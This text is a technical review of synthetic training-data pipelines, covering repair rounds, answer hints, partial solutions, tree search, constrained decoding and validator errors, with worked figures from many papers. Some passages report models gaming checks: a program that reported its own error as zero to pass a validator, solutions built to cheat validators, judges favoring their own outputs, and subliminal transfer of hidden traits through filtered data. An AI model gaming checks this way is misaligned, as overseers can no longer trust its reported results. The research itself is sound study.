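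### A single repair round

*CROP* (Li, He and Du, 2026) gives unusually complete counts for a pipeline with one repair round. The pipeline needed two rewrites of each mathematics problem, a paraphrase with the same meaning and a version with exactly one condition changed. GPT-5.1 wrote up to three pairs of rewrites per round, and a separate call to the same model critiqued them. If no pair passed, the generator tried again using the critic's reasons.

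| Outcome | Problems | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded before generation | 643 | 3.7% |
| Passed in the first round | 16,148 | 92.8% |
| Passed after repair | 446 | 2.6% |
| Failed after repair | 161 | 0.9% |

The repair round recovered 73 percent of the 607 problems it received. The first round had passed 96 percent of its problems, so those left for repair were harder. These figures do not show how much the feedback helped, because the researchers did not report how many of the same 607 problems would have passed on a fresh draw. Splitting the failures at random between repairs and fresh draws would measure this in any pipeline.

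Some failures could not be repaired because the critic accepted a pair only if the original problem also had a definite answer, and it judged that 19 of the originals behind the final failures did not. Other failures were mistakes in the rewriting. One problem described the mean of nine numbers as a nine-digit number with all its digits different, and the rewrite changed "mean" to "median". The median is 99,999, which contradicts that description.

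The pipeline excluded 643 problems, 80% of those lost, before generation because their text contained stray control characters. Such characters often appear when software misreads the backslash in a formula. For example, `\frac`, the command for a fraction, can become a page break followed by "rac". If that happened here, the lost problems were mainly ones with certain notation, and cleaning the text would have recovered more problems than the repair round did.

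### Showing the model the answer

Unlike a repair prompt, which describes what went wrong, a hint gives the model information about the right answer. In STaR, when the model fails a question, it tries again with the correct answer in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization. If the new reasoning ends in the correct answer, the pipeline keeps it and removes the hint from the training example, as if the model had reached the answer without help.

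The hint raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8 to 72.5 percent, and the share of training questions represented in the data rose from 69.7 to 86.7 percent. It also sped up learning in an addition experiment, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1 percent to 32 percent after one round of training with hints. Without hints, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

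The main objection to giving the model the correct answer as a hint is that it may write its reasoning backwards from that answer. Zelikman and colleagues also say the hint lets the model "reason backward", but they count this as an advantage because it makes a useful explanation easier to find. In their notation, the model samples its reasoning r from p(r|x, y) instead of p(r|x), where x is the question and y is the correct answer.

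The notation hides an important difference. Ordinary rejection sampling also conditions on the correct answer. It keeps each chain of reasoning in proportion to

p(r|x) · p(y|x, r)

which is the chance that the model writes the chain unaided and then reaches y from it. A model that has read y in its prompt draws from another distribution, which may favor chains that it would almost never write unaided. "Grocery cart makes the most sense" is an easy sentence to write once the prompt has identified grocery cart as the answer, but it does not help anyone find the answer. Zelikman and colleagues suggest treating the hinted model as a proposal distribution. A full correction would then weight each chain by how likely it is without the hint relative to with it, but STaR applies no such weights.

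The answer check also becomes weaker, because the model can copy the answer from its prompt. How much weaker seems to depend on the task. In the final CommonsenseQA data, hints supplied reasoning for 8.5 percent of all questions, or 39 percent of those the model had failed unaided. For the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the figures were only 0.5 percent and less than 1 percent. Almost any chain of reasoning can end in the right letter on a multiple-choice question, but the calculations in a word problem lead to a particular number, and the small model probably could not produce steps that led to the right one. With hints, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent, and that version had also trained for ten more rounds.

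Zelikman and colleagues tried drawing at higher temperatures instead of giving hints. This produced more answers that were correct but had incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models did worse than those trained without hints or extra draws. The finding may be specific to a weak model, since DART-Math used many draws from a much more capable generator and produced better models.

### Showing part of a solution

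Revealing only part of a solution makes copying harder because the model still has some work to do. Recent research has mostly tested such hints in reinforcement learning, where the model typically tries each problem several times and learns from the differences in reward. If every attempt fails, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem, much as if a retry loop had discarded it. In the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), a model that handles images and text failed all four attempts on about 26 percent of roughly 8,000 training problems when it had no hint. The failure rate fell as the hints came closer to a full solution. Training with partial solutions raised the average score on a group of benchmarks from 79.4 to 80.1.

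A partial solution can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each right independently with probability 0.01, so that p = 0.0001. It needs 10,000 attempts on average without help, but only 100 if it is given the first half. *QuestA* (2025), which adds partial solutions to hard questions, proves a similar result under idealized assumptions. If finding a solution takes on the order of 1/δ samples without a hint, a suitable hint reduces that to roughly 1/√δ or fewer.

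Real hints are less predictable. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested models of many sizes with different shares of a worked solution in the prompt, after rewording solutions where necessary to hide the final answer. Accuracy climbed steadily with the share revealed when the hint was a random selection of the solution's words, but when the hint showed the solution from the beginning, accuracy barely moved until most of it was visible. They were measuring test accuracy to forecast the performance of larger models, but the result suggests that a short opening passage will often fail to help a model solve a hard item.

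A pipeline can allow for this by increasing the hint only when necessary. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) starts with no hints. If every attempt at a problem fails, the next pass over the data includes the first part of the reference solution, and the hint can grow over later passes. Because some hints do not help, the method keeps a guided answer only if it gets a higher reward. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the reverse schedule, in which hard questions start with partial outlines of the reasoning and the hints shrink as the model improves. Both methods are meant to get the model to solve the problem unaided eventually.

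*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a hint with a repair. When all attempts fail, a second model reads one failed attempt and the reference solution, then writes a short hint aimed at the mistake. The method rejects hints that reveal the final answer or key intermediate calculations, which addresses the main objection to STaR's hints.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, used partial solutions to make fine-tuning data, which is closer to a retry pipeline. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model olympiad problems with parts of human solutions as hints, but had it write each solution from the beginning in its own way. The training set contained correct solutions written with and without hints, and covered only problems that the model solved in fewer than 4 of 16 attempts.

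They then continued with reinforcement learning and compared the results on three sets of competition problems. The model that started from the combined data did better than the one that started from unaided solutions alone. On the hardest set, the model trained on unaided solutions did worse than the model that had skipped fine-tuning. The model trained directly on human solutions did substantially worse than the one trained on the combined data. So the origin of the text matters as well as its correctness, and here text that the model wrote with help was more useful than text written by people.

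Wu and colleagues report that training on the combined data substantially raised the model's pass rate on hard training problems. Combining guided and unaided attempts is also a sensible precaution, because a partial solution could lead the model away from a method that would have worked.

### Branching from partial attempts

An ordinary retry discards the whole failed attempt, even if only the last step was wrong. Tree search keeps the earlier steps and tries new continuations from them. *FastMCTS* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) adapted Monte Carlo tree search, known from board-game programs, to generate mathematics data.

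In FastMCTS, the model writes a complete solution in numbered steps, and each step becomes a node in a tree. A node's score is the share of solutions passing through it that reached the correct answer. The search chooses a node, favoring those with high scores or few visits, and the model writes a new solution from that point to the end. FastMCTS saves the new steps in the tree as well as using them to update the node's score, which is all standard tree search would use them for, so every correct path can become a training example. On easy problems the search stays near the start of the solution to collect varied answers, while on hard problems it aims for at least one correct path.

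The researchers compared this with independent draws from the same 72-billion-parameter model, at similar cost:

| Problem set | Method | Tokens per problem | Correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, hard | Independent draws | 27,800 | 3.46 |
| English, hard | FastMCTS | 26,200 | 5.88 |
| Chinese high school, hard | Independent draws | 18,200 | 8.15 |
| Chinese high school, hard | FastMCTS | 17,400 | 13.70 |

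FastMCTS therefore used about 45 percent fewer tokens per correct solution. But solutions from the same tree can share their opening steps, so six of them usually contain less variety than six independent ones. They also no longer follow g, because the search returns more often to openings that have already led to success. The FastMCTS paper reports that the method also solved more problems at least once, but attributes this to the varied example problems the method adds to the prompt for each new branch. A pipeline of independent retries could vary its examples in the same way.

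A 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 16 of these solutions per English problem averaged 55.6 percent on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.7 percent for independent draws, a gain of 2.9 points. The paper's headline gain of 3.9 points includes a second stage of training on pairs of better and worse branches. About three quarters of the 2.9-point gain comes from two competition sets totaling 70 problems, where the difference is six correct answers. FastMCTS still led by 2.4 and 2.7 points with lower limits on solutions per problem, so some benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain.

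### Blocking invalid tokens

If candidates fail because of their form, a pipeline can prevent the failures instead of repairing them. At each step of generation, constrained decoding, or masking, blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that would make a valid result impossible. The model then chooses among the remaining tokens in proportion to their usual probabilities. For a data format such as JSON, this makes the first attempt almost always valid, though it can still fail to finish, for example if the model keeps opening brackets that it never closes.

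Masking and retrying produce different data, even though both deliver only valid outputs. Suppose the model begins half its outputs with opening A and half with opening B. Without masking, it continues A validly 1 percent of the time and B validly 99 percent of the time. Out of 200 attempts, about one valid output starts with A and 99 start with B, so retrying keeps the two openings in a ratio of 1 to 99. Masking allows both openings, because each has at least one valid continuation, and then forces a valid ending, so the ratio becomes 1 to 1.

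Half of the masked data set would then consist of outputs that make up only 1 percent of the model's valid text. A format check cannot detect this fiftyfold distortion, because every output is valid. Retrying would be worthwhile here, since it avoids the distortion and would take only two attempts per accepted output. Masking saves many more attempts when only one output in 250 is valid, as in the grammar mentioned earlier.

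Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, found the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. With masking, only about 30 percent of the strings ended in 1, because once the model had written a first 0, it had to continue to 00000.

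The exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would produce a valid result if it continued from that token without constraints. Park and colleagues call this chance the *expected future grammaticality*. In the example with two openings, the correction changes the weights of A and B from 0.5 each to 0.005 and 0.495, which restores the ratio of 1 to 99. Masking uses 1 in place of this chance for every allowed token, so it is harmless when the chance is the same for all allowed tokens at each step. It distorts the data most when some openings usually lead to errors.

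### Restoring the original proportions

Calculating the chance of a valid result exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, so practical methods estimate it. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask blocked along each path tried. After an output that starts with A, it lowers its estimate for A, so later outputs start with A less often. The proportions converge to those of g, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* points out that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

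*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) lets the model write freely and rejects invalid outputs, but excludes from later draws every invalid continuation found along the way, including those the model didn't draw. Because the method removes only invalid text, the accepted outputs follow g exactly from the first one. In some tests that generated inputs for a database program, a simpler method that excluded only the failures it had drawn still rejected over 99 percent of outputs after 1,000 samples. The new method's rejection rate fell to between 70 and 95 percent after 100 samples. The probabilities it stores apply to only one prompt, so it helps most when a pipeline needs many outputs from the same prompt and less when it needs one output for each of many items.

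A faster approximation learns the correction in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and train a small model to predict, from the current position in the grammar and the next token, whether the output will be valid. They use these predictions to adjust the masked probabilities. Averaged across grammars, the distance from g was four to five times smaller than with masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking and ended up further from g than this method. The approximation suits pipelines in which many prompts share one format.

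*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* corrects the proportions with weights. At each step, it draws a token and checks it, and if the token is invalid, excludes it and draws another. This avoids checking every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. The draws also provide an estimate of Z, the total probability of the tokens allowed at that step. Multiplying the values of Z along an output gives its weight. In the example, outputs that start with A have an average weight of 0.01 and those that start with B have 0.99, which cancels the distortion. The method develops several outputs in parallel, duplicating those with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

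The study also compared masking with drawing ten complete outputs and keeping the valid ones, which is close to an ordinary retry loop. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. "Masking" here means drawing tokens one at a time without the weights, which gives the same distribution as a full mask.

| Task | No constraint | Masking | Ten draws, keep valid | Weighted, five in parallel |
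|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Planning goals | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 52.8% |
| Molecules | 15.0% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 56.8% |
| Text patterns | 57.0% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 99.0% |

The molecule figures are average drug-likeness scores. Ten draws beat masking on the first three tasks, although the margin for planning goals is small compared with the uncertainty. Masking was far better for text patterns, probably because all ten draws sometimes failed. The weighted method matched or nearly matched the best result on every task, but it took 10.5 seconds per JSON document, compared with 6.2 for ten draws and 3.8 for masking.

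*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask in place and rewards it for the quality of complete outputs. The model can then learn to avoid openings that the mask would turn into poor results. This can improve the outputs, but it changes the model instead of restoring the proportions in which the original model would produce valid outputs.

All of these token-level methods need a validator that can judge unfinished text. A parser can do this, but an answer match or a set of unit tests usually needs a complete candidate. A pipeline may therefore use a mask to enforce the format and retry when the content check fails. The accepted candidates then follow the masked distribution conditioned on passing that check. If the check passes the same share of outputs from openings A and B, their ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many retries the pipeline allows. Comparing the masked outputs with the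 valid ones from a few hundred unmasked draws would reveal a distortion of this size before the main run.

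## Validator errors and properties the validator does not check

The calculations so far assume a validator that makes no errors. Suppose instead that it accepts a good candidate with probability t and a bad one with probability f. An attempt at an item with pass probability p then produces a correct acceptance with probability pt and a false one with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is

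pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

For a single item, this share is the same at every retry limit K, because each attempt has the same chances of a correct and a false acceptance. Writing it as odds separates the generator's contribution from the validator's:

correct : wrong = p/(1 − p) × t/f

With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, acceptance by the validator multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 19. That is enough for an easy item with p = 0.9, where fewer than 1 percent of accepted candidates are wrong. For a hard item with p = 0.02, the model writes 49 wrong candidates for every correct one, and 72 percent of accepted candidates are wrong.

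### How retries let in wrong examples

The retry limit does matter for a whole data set, because more retries let in more of the hard items, and most accepted outputs for those items are wrong. The table applies the formula to the three-type example (equal shares of items with p = 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02), now with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05.

| Retry limit | Item yield | Hard items among accepted | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among items gained since the row above |
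|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 42% | 5% | 7% | – |
| K = 3 | 62% | 10% | 12% | 21% |
| K = 10 | 83% | 20% | 19% | 42% |
| K = 100 | 100% | 33% | 28% | 70% |

Candidates accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong. Of those accepted on the tenth attempt, 59 percent are wrong, compared with 7 percent of those accepted on the first. A pipeline that logs attempt numbers can send late acceptances to a second, more expensive validator.

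Item yield becomes misleading too, because false acceptances inflate it. At K = 10 it is 83 percent, compared with 72 percent for an error-free validator. At K = 100, 87 percent of hard items get a correct solution with an error-free validator, but only 28 percent do with the validator that makes errors, because the loop usually accepts a wrong candidate before it reaches a correct one.

The problem is worst for impossible items, which have p = 0. An error-free validator always discards them. With f = 0.05, an impossible item enters the data 40 percent of the time at K = 10 and 99 percent at K = 100, always with a wrong solution. If the list contained as many impossible items as it does of each other type, the share of wrong solutions in the data would rise to 30 percent at K = 10 and 46 percent at K = 100.

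A pipeline that draws a fixed number of candidates and keeps every one that passes has the same 7 percent error share as K = 1, however many it draws. The share is this low only because few of the kept examples are hard, and 72 percent of the hard ones are still wrong.

For accepted solutions to hard items to be reliable, the validator must accept far fewer wrong ones. With t = 0.95, f would have to drop below 1.9 percent for half of the accepted hard solutions to be correct, and to 0.1 percent for 95 percent to be correct. False rejections also increase the share of accepted hard solutions that are wrong. If t fell to 0.5 and f stayed at 5 percent, that share would rise from 72 to 83 percent.

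### Weak unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan gave an early account of this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write many programs for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They used the original unit tests as the validator, then used much larger test suites to determine which accepted programs were correct. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted every number to an integer passed because the original tests contained only integers.

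Such gaps were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90 percent of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. The false acceptances also followed instructions about variable names, comments and line length less often than correct programs did, and no test measured this.

Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts, which they attribute, as above, to the hard problems that remain. Their model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval has 58 percent easy problems (p = 0.87) and 42 percent hard ones (p = 0.13), with t = 1 and f = 0.25. With these values, the formula gives the share of accepted samples that are wrong as 16 percent at K = 1 and 28 percent at K = 10.

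They also looked for the best retry limit when attempts are free but wrong programs do harm. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five or lower for all four models they plotted. In the three-type example, the best limit is seven attempts if a wrong example does as much harm as a correct one does good, and two if it does four times as much. A developer therefore needs to estimate how much wrong examples harm training before choosing K.

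Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models with imperfect validators can't produce good enough data to train competitive reasoning models. They did not train any models to test this.

### Stronger generators and the same tests

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that an item ends with a correct accepted candidate after up to N attempts:

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = pt and s = pt + (1 − p)f

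The first factor is the share of acceptances that are correct, and the result cannot exceed it, however many attempts are made. The second is the chance of accepting anything, which approaches 1 as attempts increase. Iyengar also proves that false acceptances lower the chance of a correct result by at most the number of attempts times f. A pipeline with f = 0.001 and K = 10 can therefore lose at most 1 percentage point of its correctly solved items to false acceptances, while at f = 0.05 the limit is 50 points.

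The two papers appear to disagree about which models produce more false positives because they measure different rates. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and found it was higher for weaker models. Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and found it was higher for stronger models, ranging on HumanEval from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o.

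Both can be true. Suppose a weak model has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, and a strong one has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, with t = 1 for both. The strong model's wrong programs pass twenty times as often, probably because they are nearly right. But the strong model writes so few wrong programs that they make up only 3 percent of its accepted programs, compared with 12 percent for the weak model.

A developer who switches to a stronger generator therefore can't reuse the old estimate of f. Adjusting the threshold can help if the validator gives a score, but unit tests have no such threshold. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two Llama models under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often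 under only 9.

The value of f also varies between items, which the three-type example leaves out. Iyengar found that a model judging software patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. If f follows that pattern, the example overstates how quickly errors build up as K rises, but if the hardest problems have the weakest tests, the example understates it.

### Asking the judge again

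One remedy is to check each candidate several times and accept it only if most checks pass. If the checks were independent, requiring two of three to pass would lower f from 5 percent to 0.7 percent and raise t from 95 to 99 percent. The share of accepted hard items that are wrong would fall from 72 to 26 percent.

Model judges' errors are correlated. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six judges. For answers like these, adding votes makes a wrong verdict more likely.

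Let T_k and F_k be the rates at which a majority of k checks accepts correct and wrong candidates. Iyengar proves that k checks lower the attainable share of correct acceptances exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

so that voting raises false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. On MATH-500, going from one check to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent. That is an increase of 5 percent in the first rate and 3 percent in the second. Nine checks lowered the ceiling on 61 percent of the problems, although the average across problems barely moved.

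On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure helped. Nine checks reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the average ceiling from 57 to 64 percent. A developer can find out which case applies by running several checks on a few hundred candidates with known labels.

On MATH-500, a single judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, ten times the f in the three-type example. This is a bigger problem than the small change from voting. With that judge, 44 percent of the accepted data in the example would be wrong even at K = 1. A different kind of check, such as comparing the final answer with a reference, is likely to help more than adding votes from similar judges.

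### When new valid material runs out

Some pipelines want only new examples and remove repeats of what they already have. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, a theoretical analysis of models that learn from their own verified output, describe a "contamination trap" in this setting. Let M be the chance that a candidate is valid and new, and U the chance that it is invalid. When repeats within a batch are rare, the wrong share of what the pipeline adds is about

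fU / (tM + fU)

As the collection grows, M shrinks because more of the valid candidates are repeats. If the generator produces invalid candidates at a constant rate, fU stays the same, so errors make up a growing share of additions. Suppose t = 0.95, f = 0.05 and half of all candidates are invalid. If 40 percent of candidates are valid and new, 6 percent of additions are wrong. If only 1 percent of candidates are valid and new, 72 percent of additions are wrong, even though neither the generator nor the validator has become less accurate.

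The formula counts every accepted invalid candidate, including repeats. Deduplication would remove some of these, but there are often many more possible invalid outputs than valid ones, so the generator may keep producing new invalid candidates after it has stopped producing new valid ones.

Avestimehr and colleagues conclude that f must fall in proportion to M/U to keep the error share steady. This could matter in NVIDIA's headline pipeline, where the yield of distinct headlines fell from 35 to 15 percent. If a fixed share of candidates were bad headlines that passed every check, they would make up more than twice as large a share of the last batch as of the first.

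### Correct answers that mathematics checkers reject

Rule-based checkers for mathematics have the opposite weakness, which is that they reject many correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, using answers from a strong reasoning model. They used GPT-4o's labels as the standard after comparing 1,000 of them with human judgments. More than 99 percent of the accepted answers were correct, but the checkers rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, and 22 percent on Skywork-OR1, a harder set of problems. One checker rejected 53 percent of correct answers to general science questions.

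These errors disproportionately remove hard items. Huang and colleagues found that checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers have complicated forms. A hard item then has both a low chance of being answered correctly (p) and a low chance of having a correct answer accepted (t), and the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted is the product of the two.

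*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure: 38.5 percent of responses suffer from false rejection. This is the share of *rejected* answers that were correct (87,000 out of 226,000), not the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. The researchers drew four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems. If nearly all the answers the checker accepted were correct, it rejected roughly a tenth of the correct ones, close to what Huang and colleagues found.

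For a retry pipeline, the number of affected problems matters more. Xu and colleagues also tracked a training run in which the model made eight attempts at each difficult problem. Early in the run, the checker found no correct answer for 50 percent of the problems, while model judges found none for 35 percent. A pipeline using that checker would have discarded 15 percent of the problems as unsolved although the model had solved them.

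The most common reason the validator rejected correct answers was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. The losses varied between datasets, and in a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested checkers by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning. Four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewritten answers. For the default configuration of one widely used library, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures, and adding a period after the answer could be enough to get it rejected. Real models do not produce these variants equally often, so the rates reveal weaknesses in the checkers but don't predict how many correct answers a pipeline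 would lose.

Retries can fix only some of these failures. The model may leave out the period next time, so a rejection for punctuation often wastes only one attempt. But one checker could not process any of the 634 rewritten answers that were sets of numbers. A solution to such a problem would pass only if its answer matched the reference character for character, so retries would recover few of these problems.

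The same checker systematically accepts some wrong answers because it allows a relative error of 0.01 percent. Xin found that it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when the correct answer was smaller. If the bakery in the opening example sold 15,900 rolls, the checker would accept 15,901.

A common remedy is to have a model judge recheck the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues found that this raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, while more than 98 percent of all accepted answers were correct. The answers accepted by the judge were much less reliable than the rest. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters recovered 49 percent of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, but only 68 percent of the answers it accepted were correct. A specialized judge recovered 86 percent, and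 90 percent of the answers it accepted were correct.

Judges also have weaknesses that rules lack. In the same study, judges that wrote out their reasoning readily accepted answers made of empty characters or garbled text, while those that gave only a verdict were more robust. Recording which validator accepted each example therefore helps, because a developer can then audit or remove the recovered answers separately.

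### Validators that reject everything

Stroebl and colleagues considered false rejection the smaller problem, because further attempts can produce another correct candidate. They acknowledged that a validator might reject every correct solution to a problem but were unsure whether this happens in practice. Validators written by models often do this.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models each write validators for 222 agent tasks, such as changing a customer's order or fixing a software bug. They ran the validators on valid solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to cheat. Depending on the model, the validators accepted 21 to 70 percent of valid solutions and rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid ones. Those written by GPT-6-astra, the best model overall, accepted 67 percent of valid solutions and rejected 95 percent of invalid ones.

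Most false rejections came from validators that rejected every solution to their task. In records for nine models, these validators accounted for 88 to 96 percent of each model's false rejections. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, about a third of the validators rejected every solution, and the rest rejected only a few percent of valid solutions.

An average acceptance rate does not show this pattern, just as an average pass probability did not show the effect of the misleading prompt template. If t is 1 on two thirds of tasks and 0 on the rest, the pipeline discards a third of the items at any retry limit, however easy they are.

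One validator for a banking task had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless query for looking up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid test solutions used the query, so the validator rejected them all. The model had tested its validator only with a solution that did not use the query, and even that test never passed because the model had used up its budget for running code.

In other cases a test passed, but its solution shared the validator's mistaken assumption. Yin and colleagues suggest testing each validator with solutions that vary in ways the task permits and solutions that break a single requirement, but they did not measure how well this works. Running at least one known good solution through each validator before the main run would expose any that reject everything, though finding that solution may require a person or a stronger model.

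People also write faulty validators. Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of their original 267 tasks because of defects in the source benchmarks. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found 28 validator defects while building a software benchmark. Twenty-four caused validators to reject correct work, and two caused them to accept incorrect work. In one of those two cases, the validator accepted a 134-line program that was supposed to simulate fluid flow but only evaluated formulas printed in the task description. The program reported its own error as zero, and the validator used that figure instead of calculating the error itself.

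Checking whether rejected candidates agree with one another can help tell a hard item from a broken validator. In the same audit, three models produced identical currency figures that disagreed with the reference because the task description never mentioned a scale factor. Like the repeated calls to forbidden tools in AgentDrift, such agreement is a reason to inspect the validator, but it isn't proof of an error, because models can share a mistake. In another case, four candidates agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, and the reference was right.

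### Judges that prefer a style

Even if a judge accepts only good candidates, it may accept some kinds more readily than others. Let a(y) be the chance that the model writes candidate y, and v(y) the chance that the judge accepts it. The accepted candidates for an item then follow a distribution proportional to a(y)·v(y). For example, if half of the good solutions are in one style and half in another, and the judge accepts 95 percent of the first and 50 percent of the second, the accepted data will contain the two styles in a ratio of nearly two to one, whatever the retry limit.

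Models may favor their own style. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models could often distinguish their own summaries from those of other models and people, and tended to rate their own higher. Fine-tuning that made a model better at recognizing its own text also strengthened this preference.

A pipeline that uses one model as both generator and judge may therefore accept errors that fit the model's habits and reject good text that does not. Using a judge from another model family removes the direct connection between generator and judge, but the MATH-500 results show that different judges still share many mistakes. Comparing the judge's acceptance rates on good candidates from several sources would reveal a strong preference for one source.

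### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

An answer check can be perfectly accurate and still accept solutions with unsound reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses will choose the right letter a quarter of the time, so the answer match has f = 0.25 as a check on the reasoning. If the model reasons soundly on 2 percent of attempts and guesses on the rest, only about 8 percent of the accepted solutions will be sound.

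In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between answer accuracy and reasoning quality in medicine. They trained Qwen3-8B on a much larger DeepSeek model's worked solutions to US medical licensing exam questions. They then split the trained model's reasoning into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge whether each step contained a factual error.

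Training raised the student's accuracy by majority vote over 64 answers from 74.7 to 84.4 percent, but it also raised the share of faulty reasoning steps from 30.6 to 50.3 percent. The teacher's solutions had 17.3 percent faulty steps, so the student did not simply copy the teacher's errors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without having the knowledge to get each claim right.

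Keeping only correct answers would not have solved the problem. On the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share of faulty steps still rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent. The trained student averaged seven steps per solution, so a typical solution with a correct answer would contain two or three faulty steps. The study did not build a data set from these solutions, but a pipeline that generated solutions with this student and checked only the answers would accept them.

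The judge's exact percentages are uncertain because different judges gave different figures, but all of them found a higher error rate after training. The increase remained when the model judge was not shown the correct answer. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them also found an increase, with errors in 27.4 percent of the steps from before training and 40.7 percent of those from after it, compared with 2.4 percent of the teacher's.

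The pattern held for several students and a second medical test, but not for every model:

| Student | Test | Accuracy before and after | Faulty steps before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Licensing exam | 78.9%, 86.8% | 31.5%, 37.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Licensing exam | 66.8%, 73.6% | 31.2%, 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | MedMCQA | 59.6%, 59.4% | 32.2%, 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Licensing exam | 48.6%, 67.6% | 56.5%, 49.1% |

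Mistral-7B started with much weaker answers and reasoning, and training improved both. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations, the share of faulty steps also fell slightly, from 9.2 to 8.6 percent. The risk is therefore greatest when checking a short answer leaves most of a long explanation unchecked and the student model is already good enough to imitate the form of such explanations. For such data, a pipeline needs to check at least a sample of individual steps.

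### Traits that pass through a correct filter

A trained model can pick up some properties of the generator even though no single example contains anything wrong. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats, for example, continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers, which never mention cats, sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal and may answer with cat puns.

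No check on individual examples would catch this, because every sequence is a valid list of numbers. Rejection sampling doesn't remove it either, because it preserves the relative probabilities of all passing outputs. If the trait makes the teacher slightly more likely to generate certain numbers, the accepted data will have the same bias.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when their base models differed. They also proved that if the two start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher. The proof doesn't depend on what the text means. The signal lies in patterns that have a similar effect only on models with similar parameters.

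Many retry pipelines meet this condition because they train a model on its own filtered output or on that of a closely related model. A system prompt or earlier fine-tuning that gives the generator an unwanted trait could therefore affect the student. Generating the data with an unrelated model should reduce this risk, but the student could still learn traits that are visible in the text.

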